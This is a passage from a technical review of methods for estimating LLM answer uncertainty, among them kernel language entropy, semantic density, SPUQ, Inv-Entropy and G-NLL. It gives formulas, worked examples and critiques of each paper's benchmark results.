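The eigenvalue score counts groups, so it depends little on how evenly the answers divide among them. Three clean groups score 3 whether they contain eight, one and one answers or four, three and three. The average dissimilarity is 0.34 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. Lin and colleagues also tested a third aggregator, eccentricity, which uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors as coordinates and measures how far the answers lie from their centre.

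Lin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-3.5, on three question-answering datasets with twenty answers per question. Across these experiments, the choice among the three aggregators made little difference and mattered less than the choice of comparer. For LLaMA on TriviaQA, answering only the half of the questions with the lowest average dissimilarity raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. The three aggregators scored between 0.847 and 0.853 on the area under the accuracy curve, a measure Farquhar and colleagues also used, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.870 for a perfect ordering. For LLaMA 2 on the same dataset, however, semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.940 against 0.931.

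### Kernel language entropy

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) propose an entropy measure meant to distinguish related answers from unrelated ones. They argue that clustering separates "apple" from "granny smith" just as strongly as from "house". They score each pair of answers in both directions, giving 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two scores. Equivalent answers get a weight of 2, and contradictory ones get 0.

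The aggregator treats the answers as points in a network with these weights on the links. It uses the plain Laplacian, L = D − W, to compute a heat kernel:

K = e^(−tL)

The name comes from physics. If a unit of heat starts at answer i and flows along the links for a time t, K_ij is the amount that reaches answer j. Closely related answers exchange heat quickly. Nikitin and colleagues then rescale K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and take its von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states:

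KLE = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

The λ_i are now the eigenvalues of the rescaled K. They are never negative and add up to 1, so this is Shannon entropy with eigenvalues in place of probabilities.

Three extreme cases show the difference from semantic entropy. With ten answers and t = 0.3, a common setting, the scores are:

| Relation between every pair of answers | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
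|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 0 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Contradictory | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy is also a special case of the kernel version. Suppose K has one block for each cluster, and every entry in a block equals the cluster's probability divided by its number of answers. The nonzero eigenvalues are then the cluster probabilities, so the two entropies are equal.

Nikitin and colleagues compared measures on 60 combinations of twelve models and five datasets, and the heat kernel did best overall. It needs no token probabilities. For Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the two largest models, the AUROC was as follows:

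| Dataset | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The lead over semantic entropy is clear, but the lead over P(True) is no more than 0.02 on four of the five datasets, with error margins of about 0.03. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that P(True) might catch up in more capable models.

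### Scores for individual answers

Most of these measures give one number per question, but an application often has to decide whether to show a particular answer. Lin and colleagues call a score for a single answer "confidence" and a score for the whole question "uncertainty". An answer's degree divided by m works as a confidence score. In the engraver example, this score is 0.6 for 1741 and 0.1 for 1752.

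Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, also use the model's probabilities. To score an answer y, they generate M different reference answers, each with a length-normalised probability p_i, and compute

SD(y) = Σ_i p_i K(y, y_i) / Σ_i p_i

K(y, y_i) = 1 − P(contradiction) − ½ P(neutral)

An entailment model provides the two probabilities in K. A reference answer counts fully if it is equivalent to y, half if it is unrelated and not at all if it contradicts y. If the references are 1741, 1747 and 1752, with the made-up geometric means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 used earlier, their semantic densities are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

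Qiu and Miikkulainen generate the references with diverse beam search instead of ordinary random sampling. The search looks for answers that are both probable and different from each other. The method counts each distinct answer once and uses its probability in place of its frequency, so it needs fewer samples, and four references were usually enough. The drawback is that it requires token probabilities.

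Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets. On TriviaQA, it scored between 0.83 and 0.87, while semantic entropy scored between 0.66 and 0.69. That gap exaggerates the difference, because the test put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Qiu and Miikkulainen scored every distinct answer to a question, but semantic entropy gives all of those answers the same score, so it can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. It was also designed for random samples, and the test used the output of the beam search instead. The degree score is a fairer comparison. It came first in the other two combinations and scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on TriviaQA.

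### Nearest-neighbour entropy

Nguyen and colleagues designed their measure for the longer answers that newer models tend to give. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini averaged between four and five words per answer, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. For n answers a₁ to a_n, their semantic nearest neighbour entropy is

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp( f(a_i, a_j) / τ )

where f is the similarity between two answers and τ is a positive constant. The inner sum is large when an answer has close neighbours, and the minus sign turns closeness into low uncertainty. For two answers with τ = 1, the score falls from −1.31 when they have nothing in common to −1.69 when they are identical. The negative values don't affect the ranking.

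The constant τ controls how much weight the measure gives to the nearest neighbours. When τ is small, the measure depends almost entirely on the most similar answers, and as τ grows large, it ranks questions in roughly the same order as the average similarity between their answers. With a suitable choice of f, the measure reduces to discrete semantic entropy.

Averaged over five question-answering datasets, SNNE scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for six models, 0.01 to 0.04 above discrete semantic entropy. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini. The scores of Lin and colleagues and the heat-kernel entropy were at most marginally better than discrete semantic entropy, unlike in *Kernel Language Entropy*. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answers, which leave less room for partial agreement.

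SNNE's lead was wider on summaries. Nguyen and colleagues measured it by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is the gain in quality from rejecting the most uncertain outputs, as a share of the gain from a perfect ordering. When they judged quality by BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's word representations, SNNE reached a PRR of 0.64 and discrete semantic entropy reached 0.37.

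Their preferred comparer is ROUGE-L, which ignores meaning and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, in order but not necessarily adjacent. On summaries and translations it did at least as well as an entailment model or a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Word overlap may work well on long outputs, where entailment is rare. But the tests also used word overlap to mark the question-answering results, and ROUGE-L to mark some of the others, which may favour a comparer that also measures word overlap.

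Also, the nearest-neighbour formula probably does not explain the gain. Changing τ from 0.1 to 100 left the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B between 0.830 and 0.832. At τ = 100, the formula should rank questions almost exactly as average ROUGE-L similarity does, yet the paper's AUROC for average similarity is only 0.79. Some other difference between the two calculations must account for most of the gap.

### When the comparer is wrong

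Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have spent their effort on the wrong component. Most new measures change the aggregator and borrow a comparer that someone built for another purpose. To test the borrowed comparers, they assembled pairs of answers to questions from NQ-Open:

| Comparer | Pairs | Correct relation | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Contradictory | 0.91 |
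| Hidden states of the model | A right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | Contradictory | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | The shortest and longest correct answers | Equivalent | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Equivalent | 0.27 |

In one of the sentence-encoder pairs, the first answer names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and the second names Alfred Wallace. The eigenvalue score counts two such contradictory answers as 1.05 meanings if their similarity is 0.91. It counts two equivalent answers with a similarity of 0.29 as 1.55 meanings.

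The sentence encoder also gave a similarity of only 0.36 to a correct sentence and its bare reference answer. This makes the high scores for contradictory answers a more serious problem, because equivalent answers don't always score higher. The researchers chose pairs that were likely to cause errors, so these averages don't show how often the comparison methods fail on ordinary samples. On the short answers that Kuhn and colleagues checked by hand, their entailment model was seldom wrong.

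Hoche and colleagues then trained a sentence encoder to recognise answers that state the same fact. They sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and an LLM judge marked each answer against the reference. Each training example combined two right answers and one wrong answer to the same question. Training pushed the two right answers to be at least 0.2 more similar to each other than a right answer was to the wrong one. Because the wrong answer shared the topic and often the phrasing, the encoder had to rely on the fact itself. The final AUROC was 0.759, but only 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions.

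They put the new comparer into existing measures without changing the aggregators. They tested these on 18 combinations of models and datasets, half of them with questions about images. None of the models or datasets had been used in the training.

| Aggregator | Mean AUROC, usual comparer | Mean AUROC, trained comparer |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
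| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues of S | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The strongest measure with an existing comparer was another version of kernel language entropy, at 0.682. Across all variants, the new comparer improved 120 of 126 results. It was also about thirty times faster than an entailment model, because it processes each answer once rather than once per pair.

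These results weaken the case for graded similarity itself. Computing semantic entropy requires turning the new similarities into yes-or-no decisions, and Hoche and colleagues set the threshold for this at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the score for discrete semantic entropy rose to 0.751, almost level with the best graded measure. They found the 0.7 threshold by looking at the test results, so a user couldn't count on the same improvement. Still, much of the advantage of graded measures may come from reducing the effect of a poor comparer's errors.

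The improvement is also larger because the baselines were weak. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.577 on TriviaQA here, far below its results in the *Nature* paper. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on the length or form of the answers, which is realistic but makes them harder for an entailment model to compare. They also used DeBERTa by default to compare answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers.

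It would be misleading to call the improved measures unsupervised, because their comparer was trained on about 31,600 judgements of whether an answer was correct, though they need no labels for a new model or dataset. Ordinary entailment models also learn from labels, but those labels describe how two sentences relate, not whether either is true. A fair comparison would therefore include other methods that learn from correctness labels, such as embedding regression, but the main results include none. Hoche and colleagues say they wanted to find the limiting component, not to introduce a supervised uncertainty method.

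The labels could also have affected what the comparer learned. Training pulled right answers together but never did the same for two wrong answers that agree. If the encoder learned to keep wrong answers apart even when they state the same thing, it would inflate the uncertainty scores for wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues argue that it learned to detect agreement rather than truth. In their example, two wordings of the claim that Madrid is the capital of France scored 0.980, and two wordings of the correct answer scored 0.975. One example is weak evidence, and a test on many pairs of matching wrong answers would be more convincing.

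### Answers that imply or exclude each other

A single similarity number can't express every relation between two answers. "In the 1740s" and "1741" differ but can both be true, whereas "1741" and "1747" contradict each other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027), a proposal first posted in July 2026, uses one-way entailment and contradiction, two kinds of verdict that semantic entropy discards.

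Their program first clusters the answers as usual. If one cluster entails another but not the reverse, it adds the probability of the more general answer to the more specific one. It keeps only the most specific answers, rescales their totals to add up to 1, and takes the entropy, called implication graph entropy (IGE). The final score, logical graph uncertainty, is

LGU = (1 + InS) × IGE

where InS is the share of pairs among the remaining answers that contradict each other.

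Suppose five of ten answers say 1741, four say "in the 1740s" and one says 1752. Semantic entropy is 0.94. Since 1741 implies the 1740s, the program combines those two answers, which leaves shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. The two remaining years contradict each other, so InS is 1 and the final score is 0.65. The score can also exceed semantic entropy. If four answers say 1741, three say 1747 and three say "in the 1740s", the score is 1.38 and semantic entropy is 1.09.

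The method should also help with answers of unequal length, which the entailment model handled poorly in the tests by Hoche and colleagues. A long correct answer usually entails a short one, but the short one may not entail the long one. In that case, semantic entropy counts them as two meanings, while the logical version merges them.

Dong and colleagues tested eight models on four datasets. The logical measure's largest gain in AUROC over semantic entropy was about 0.07, for Falcon-7b-instruct on Natural Questions, where it scored 0.752 against 0.681. Kernel language entropy scored 0.732 in the same test, and the error margins were around 0.05, so the logical measure's lead over it is uncertain. Across all 96 combinations of model, dataset and test score, the logical measure came first in about half. Its gains over semantic entropy tended to be larger where more questions had answers that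 implied one another.

The formula still counts compatible answers as different if neither implies the other. A model that names Lyon, Lille and Nice as cities in France scores ln 3, or 1.10, the same as its semantic entropy, because the program leaves out only the extra penalty for contradiction. Favouring specific answers can also hide doubt. If nine answers say "in the 1740s" and one says 1741, all the probability moves to 1741 and the score is zero, although the model named that year only once.

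## Rewording the question: uncertainty as sensitivity to the input

The measures described so far compare answers to a single wording of the question. Another group also varies the wording. A model that has learned the answer should give it however the question is worded, so an answer that changes with the wording deserves less trust. Researchers use the term "perturbation" for a rewording that is meant to keep the meaning.

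Perturbations can expose errors that resampling tends to miss. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The model answered "No" with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is older. At that probability, ten repeated samples would contain fewer than one "Yes" on average. *SPUQ* then reworded the question in four ways. The model was confident each time, but it answered "Yes" to two versions, with probabilities of 83% and 94%, and "No" to the other two, with 95% and 97%.

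### SPUQ: agreement with the original answer

SPUQ is short for sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification. In its main version, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of the question in one call.
2. The model under test answers the original question and each paraphrase.
3. The program measures how similar each new answer is to the original answer and takes a weighted average.

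If x₀ is the original question, y₀ its answer, and x_i and y_i a paraphrase and its answer, the confidence score is

c = Σ_i w_i s(y₀, y_i) / Σ_i w_i

where s is a similarity between two texts and the weight w_i is s(x₀, x_i). A paraphrase that has drifted away from the original therefore counts for less. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four new answers match the original, so the confidence is 0.50.

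Gao and colleagues also tried lighter perturbations. They added meaningless tokens such as line breaks or extra question marks, or replaced the system message "You are a helpful assistant" with a near-equivalent. Paraphrasing gave the best results in more than half of the tests. The benefit of adding perturbed inputs levelled off at about five.

The main measure of SPUQ's performance was expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Over five models and four question-answering datasets, SPUQ cut this error by about half compared with the alternatives, including ordinary resampling. On a summarisation task, the error fell from 0.393 to 0.214 for GPT-3 and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT.

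Rewording explains only part of SPUQ's improvement in calibration, because SPUQ usually raises the temperature as well. The settings that Gao and colleagues selected for GPT-4 on one dataset added either 0.3 or 1.3 to the original temperature of 0.7. Answers disagree more at a higher temperature, which lowers confidence scores that were too high. Low calibration error is also weak evidence that a measure can tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that gave every answer a confidence equal to the system's overall accuracy would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5.

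Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases to find which errors some change of wording or settings would correct, and about ten paraphrases were enough to settle most cases. Even when an error was correctable, the typical question got a right answer from only 17% of the paraphrases with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. At 17%, four paraphrases would all miss the right answer 47% of the time, and nine would all miss it 19% of the time. Rewording can still flag some of these errors, because the model may give different wrong answers to different paraphrases, but it can't flag an error that stays the same under every wording.

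### Clarifying the question instead

A model's answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to separate this cause from the model's lack of knowledge. A language model first writes several clarifications of the question, each settling on one reading. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify the US and another France. The model under test then answers each clarified version several times.

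Pooling all these answers gives a total entropy, which splits into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average over C of H(Y | x, C)

Here x is the question, Y the answer and C the clarification. The last term is the entropy that remains after clarification, averaged over the clarified versions. The middle term, the mutual information between answer and clarification, measures how much the answer depends on how the question is interpreted. Suppose there are two equally likely clarifications, and the model always gives one name for the US and another for France. The total entropy is 0.69, and all of it comes from ambiguity because none remains after clarification. If the model instead gives each name half the time under both clarifications, the total is still 0.69, but all of it remains after clarification and none comes from ambiguity.

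Gao and colleagues treat disagreement between paraphrases as epistemic uncertainty, while Hou and colleagues treat disagreement between clarifications as aleatoric. Both choices make sense, because a paraphrase should keep the question's meaning and a clarification should narrow it. But a language model writes both, and it may narrow the meaning when asked to paraphrase or only reword the question when asked to clarify.

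Hou and colleagues tested how well total entropy detects wrong answers from GPT-3.5, using 200 questions from each of two datasets. For this test, they generated the versions of each question by asking a model to rephrase it, so the results are also evidence about rewording. On Natural Questions, total entropy had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, total entropy had an AUROC of 0.897 and semantic entropy 0.882, a difference too small to mean much with 200 questions.

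The ambiguity term did better at identifying ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous, its AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. Replacing the generated clarifications with the dataset's own raised the AUROC to 0.898, so the main weakness is the model that writes the clarifications, which often misses the ambiguity. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two.

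### Adding rewordings to semantic entropy

The simplest way to combine rewording with semantic entropy is to pool the answers to several wordings and cluster them as usual. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with three paraphrases and eight answers to each. The method uses a sentence encoder to measure how similar each paraphrase is to the original, and discards those with a similarity below 0.6, which may have changed the meaning, or above 0.95, which are nearly copies.

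They also replaced the clustering. Their program merges identical answers first, then answers that a sentence encoder rates above 0.92, then answers that an entailment model matches. Finally it reconsiders the borderline pairs. They tested the two changes separately and together on two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with questions from TriviaQA and from SQuAD, the latter both with and without the supporting passage. The mean AUROC over these six settings was:

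| | Usual clustering | New clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Three paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.79 |

With the usual clustering, rewording helped in three settings and hurt in the other three. With the new clustering, rewording added 0.016 on average, nearly all of it from Qwen3-14B on questions without a passage. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the clustering. This fits the evidence from graded measures that how answers are compared often matters more than the formula applied afterwards.

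### Why instability suggests error

In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for perturbing the input. They replace the language model with a simple function f̂ that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. The truth is another such function, f*, which nobody can observe directly. But we do know which changes to the input leave the output of f* unchanged, just as we know that a paraphrase has the same right answer as the original question.

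Starting at an input x₀, they make small random moves, of typical size σ, only in directions in which f* stays constant to a first approximation. Their Lemma 2.1 gives the variance of the model's output under these moves:

Var[f̂(x′)] / σ² = ‖∇f̂(x₀)‖² sin²θ + O(σ)

The gradient ∇f̂ points in the direction in which the model's output rises fastest, and ‖∇f̂‖ is its length. θ is the angle between this gradient and the gradient of the truth, and O(σ) is an error that vanishes as the moves get smaller. The output barely changes when the two gradients point the same way, since sin θ is then zero, and it varies more as they diverge.

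Suppose the inputs are u and v, and the truth depends only on u, with f* = u, but the model has learned f̂ = u + 0.5v. Changes that preserve the truth affect only v, so the model's output has variance 0.25σ² under them. The formula gives the same value, since the squared length of the model's gradient is 1.25, sin²θ is 0.2, and 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25.

The lemma shows that a model has a fault if its output varies under harmless changes, but a faulty model doesn't always vary. A model that has learned f̂ = u + 3 shows no variation and is wrong by 3 everywhere, much like a language model that repeats a misconception for every paraphrase of a question. Song and colleagues describe the lemma as too simple to model language models realistically, since language models output sequences of tokens and nobody can sample exactly from the set of equivalent questions. They use the lemma to motivate their measure,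 which doesn't follow from it mathematically.

### Inv-Entropy

Most measures look at the spread of answers to a question. Inv-Entropy, short for inverse entropy, looks at the spread of questions associated with an answer. Song and colleagues argue that this direction is more stable, because quite different prompts often lead to similar answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write nine rewordings of the question, which makes ten prompts with the original.
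2. Compute the similarity of every pair of prompts.
3. Have the model answer each prompt five times.
4. Pick one of the five answers at random for each prompt, compute the similarity of every pair of picked answers, and calculate the score.
5. Repeat step 4 thirty times, drawing from the same stored answers, and average the scores.

The repeated draws let the score reflect the randomness of sampling as well as the effect of the wording.

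To calculate the score, the program turns the similarities into two matrices of probabilities. With a(x_i, x_j) for the similarity of prompts i and j, the first is

P_x[i, j] = a(x_i, x_j) / Σ_k a(x_i, x_k)

and P_y is the same for the answers. Each row adds up to 1, so we can read a matrix as the rules of a random walk. From prompt i, the walk moves to prompt j with probability P_x[i, j], and similar prompts are more likely destinations. The product P_y P_x describes a walk of two steps, first to a similar answer and then from that answer's prompt to a similar prompt. Song and colleagues define the probability of prompt i given answer j as the entry of this product in row j and column i. The score, equation (5) in the paper, is

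H = −Σ_i P(x_i | y_i) ln P(x_i | y_i)

Suppose any two of the ten prompts have a similarity of 0.9. Each row of similarities then adds up to 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, so P_x has 1/9.1 = 0.110 on its diagonal and 0.9/9.1 = 0.099 elsewhere. If all the answers are identical, every entry of P_y is 0.1, and so is every entry of the product. If all the answers are unrelated, with similarity 0, P_y leaves the walk where it is and the product equals P_x. The table adds an intermediate case with the engraver's split of six, three and one:

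| Answers to the ten prompts | Diagonal entries of P_y P_x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| Six, three and one | 0.101, 0.103 and 0.110 | 2.33 |
| All unrelated | 0.110 | 2.43 |

The score rises with disagreement, as it should, but only over a narrow range. In this example it depends almost entirely on the number of different answers, so a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both score 2.32. The eigenvalue score of Lin and colleagues has the same property.

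Despite its name, the score is not an ordinary conditional entropy. Equation (5) uses only the diagonal entries, which pair each prompt with its own answer. These don't form a probability distribution, since they add up to 1.10 in the last row of the table. Ordinary conditional entropy uses every entry and weights each row by the probability of the answer. In this example it would fall from 2.3026 for identical answers to 2.3021 for unrelated ones, when it should rise.

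Whether the score rises or falls as the answers diverge also depends on the number of prompts. The quantity −p ln p increases until p reaches about 0.37 and then decreases. With ten similar prompts, the diagonal entries stay far below that point. With only two prompts (the original question and one rewording) at similarity 0.9, the entries are 0.50 for identical answers and 0.53 for unrelated ones, so the score falls from 0.69 to 0.68 when it should rise. Song and colleagues use the same number of prompts for every question, which keeps the scores comparable in this respect.

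### Breeding rewordings with a genetic algorithm

Song and colleagues generate rewordings by asking ChatGPT for paraphrases and by using GAAP (genetic algorithm-based adversarial perturbation), which they designed to produce more varied wordings.

GAAP first selects the keywords of the question. It creates a population of variants, each with one keyword deleted or replaced by a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term from WordNet, a database of word relations. In every round, it randomly selects variants, favouring those closest in meaning to the original. It cuts pairs of them at a random point and swaps the ends, then replaces or deletes another keyword in each result. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when even the closest variant has a similarity to the original below 0.7. The final set includes variants from several rounds, because later ones usually differ more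 from the original.

GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on all three datasets where Song and colleagues compared them, with both of their models. But GAAP's variants can change the question's meaning. One of Song and colleagues' examples asks which golfer won both the British and US Open championships in 1982. Of its ten variants, four ask about a "driver" and two about a "medalist". A model that knows the fact well may still name Tom Watson, since the two tournaments identify him. Part of GAAP's advantage may therefore come from testing whether an answer stays the same when the question is distorted, rather than when it is faithfully reworded.

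### What the tests found

Song and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B on three question-answering datasets, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and GSM8K. They used ChatGPT's paraphrases for the main comparison, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked the answers everywhere except on MMLU. They also excluded MMLU questions that make little sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" The AUROC was as follows:

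| Dataset | Semantic entropy, GPT-3.5 | Best rival, GPT-3.5 | Inv-Entropy, GPT-3.5 | Semantic entropy, Llama | Inv-Entropy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.796 |
| SciQ | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.702 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.675 | 0.703 | 0.612 | 0.631 |
| MMLU | 0.518 | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.695 | 0.511 | 0.582 |

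With GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy scored highest on all five datasets. The best rival on each was either the average-dissimilarity score of Lin and colleagues or LUQ, which measures how far the sampled answers support each other. The error margins are around 0.05, so only the lead on MMLU is clear, and even that depends on the model used to compare texts. The table shows results with an entailment model, but with one of the two sentence encoders tested, Inv-Entropy scored only 0.634 on MMLU.

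The appendix gives a sample of 1,000 questions per dataset, but the reported error margins of 0.05 are typical of about 100 questions. With 1,000, they should be about 0.02. Many of the percentages in the paper's temperature tests are also exact multiples of 1/98, which again suggests about 100 questions.

Inv-Entropy requires 50 answers per question, plus a request for the paraphrases. Song and colleagues do not state how many answers the rival measures received. When they gave Inv-Entropy only one answer per prompt, its mean AUROC over the five datasets fell from 0.741 to 0.681, barely above LUQ's 0.670. Much of Inv-Entropy's lead may therefore come from the extra answers.

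The results for kernel language entropy, one of the measures compared with Inv-Entropy, point to a fault in the comparison. With GPT-3.5, it scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on every dataset. A score consistently below 0.5 means that the measure separates right answers from wrong ones but ranks them in the wrong order, so a reversed sign or some other setup error seems likely. On TriviaQA at temperature 1.4, it scored 0.155. Reversing the order would change that to 0.845, higher than Inv-Entropy's 0.810.

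The Llama results are also odd because every measure except kernel language entropy scores lower on each successive dataset in the table. Nothing about these datasets would suggest such a regular decline, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The temperature also affects the comparison. The rivals' TriviaQA scores in the GPT-3.5 test match the scores that the appendix lists for temperature 0.3, at which repeated answers to one prompt hardly vary. The appendix also compares the measures at higher temperatures on TriviaQA, this time with a sentence encoder as the comparer for Inv-Entropy:

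| Temperature | Semantic entropy | Best rival | Inv-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.579 | 0.734 | 0.870 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.827 |
| 1.4 | 0.732 | 0.817 | 0.810 |

Inv-Entropy's lead over the best rival shrinks from 0.136 to zero as the temperature rises. Rewording seems most useful when sampling alone produces little variety. That makes it attractive for commercial models whose users can't set the temperature but can still change the question.

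*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* provides an independent check on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. It allowed five answers per question. For SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, these were answers to the original question and four rewordings, so Inv-Entropy had a tenth of its usual number. The AUROC below is an average over four models, with 500 questions per dataset:

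| Measure | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.783 | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.781 |

Kernel language entropy worked normally here, which is more reason to suspect the other test. Inv-Entropy had the lowest mean of the eleven sampling measures compared, but its scores were the best calibrated on average after being converted to probabilities.

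The two rewording measures ranked first and second of the eleven on TriviaQA but last and second to last on CoQA, a difference the averages don't show. TriviaQA questions stand alone and the model must answer from memory, whereas CoQA questions belong to a conversation about a passage. A short follow-up question is hard to reword without its context, and when the model has the passage, a wrong answer may have less to do with missing knowledge. In Tong and colleagues' tests, too, the gains from rewording came from questions without a passage.

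### When a rewording changes the question

If a rewording changes the meaning, a different answer may be correct, and the measure will then indicate uncertainty where there is none. Song and colleagues acknowledge that rewordings can change the meaning, but say that their method reweights each rewording by its similarity to the other prompts and answers.

The formula gives a stray prompt less weight only while the answers agree. Take nine prompts with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 and a stray tenth with a similarity of 0.7 to each of them. If all ten answers are identical, the stray prompt's diagonal entry is 0.084 and the others are 0.102. But if the stray prompt gets a different answer because it asks something else, which is the case that matters, its entry rises to 0.137 and the score goes from 2.30 to 2.37. If the tenth prompt had been a faithful rewording with a similarity of 0.9, a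 different answer would have raised the score only to 2.32. At least in this example, a stray rewording has about five times the effect of a faithful one, which is the opposite of the effect promised in the reply.

SPUQ's weights help because they reduce the influence of a distant paraphrase, whatever answer it gets. Tong and colleagues' filter removes such paraphrases altogether. Both depend on a similarity score that drops when the meaning changes. Hoche and colleagues found that a sentence encoder rated answers as very similar even when the key fact differed. If encoders treat questions the same way, a paraphrase that swaps one name or date could pass the filter.

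A paraphraser may also settle on one reading of an ambiguous question without anyone noticing. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026), which presents a method for detecting ambiguous questions, tries to prevent this by forbidding the perturbation step from rewriting the question or choosing an interpretation. The step can only apply simple rules or replace or delete the words that matter most to the model. Such edits can still damage the question, as GAAP's replacement of "golfer" with "driver" shows.

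## Whether one answer is enough: sequence probability and hidden states

Inv-Entropy uses fifty answers to score one question, and semantic entropy usually uses ten. Anyone running a busy service would rather generate only one, and there is an argument that one should be enough. A language model is a fixed function, so its weights and the question determine the probability of each answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this through the network. The hidden states determine the token probabilities, which determine how probability divides among meanings, and some information is lost at each step. In principle, the hidden states therefore contain everything that sampling could reveal, though extracting it is harder. Liang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between the work of sampling answers and the work of training a probe on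 labelled data.

### The probability of the greedy answer

The cheapest candidate is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer:

G-NLL = −Σ_t ln max p(token_t | question, earlier tokens)

For a greedy answer with probability 0.36, G-NLL is 1.02.

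Researchers already used this kind of number as a simple baseline. Aichberger and colleagues justify it with scoring rules. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what then happens, and it is proper if an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. To get an uncertainty measure, draw an answer from the model and compute the penalty that the model should expect for its own forecast:

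- The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln p(y) for the drawn answer y. The expected penalty is the entropy, or semantic entropy if the outcomes are meanings.
- The zero-one score gives no penalty if y is the most probable answer, and a penalty of 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is 1 − p(y*), where y* is the most probable answer.

For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the zero-one rule gives 0.5. The zero-one rule uses only the top answer's probability, p, and its score of 1 − p ranks questions in the same order as −ln p, the quantity G-NLL estimates. The derivation gives G-NLL the same kind of theoretical justification as entropy, but it doesn't show that G-NLL detects more errors. The zero-one rule also ignores how the remaining probability is divided, so a model whose top answer has probability 0.5 gets the same score whether it has one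 rival answer at 0.5 or fifty at 0.01 each.

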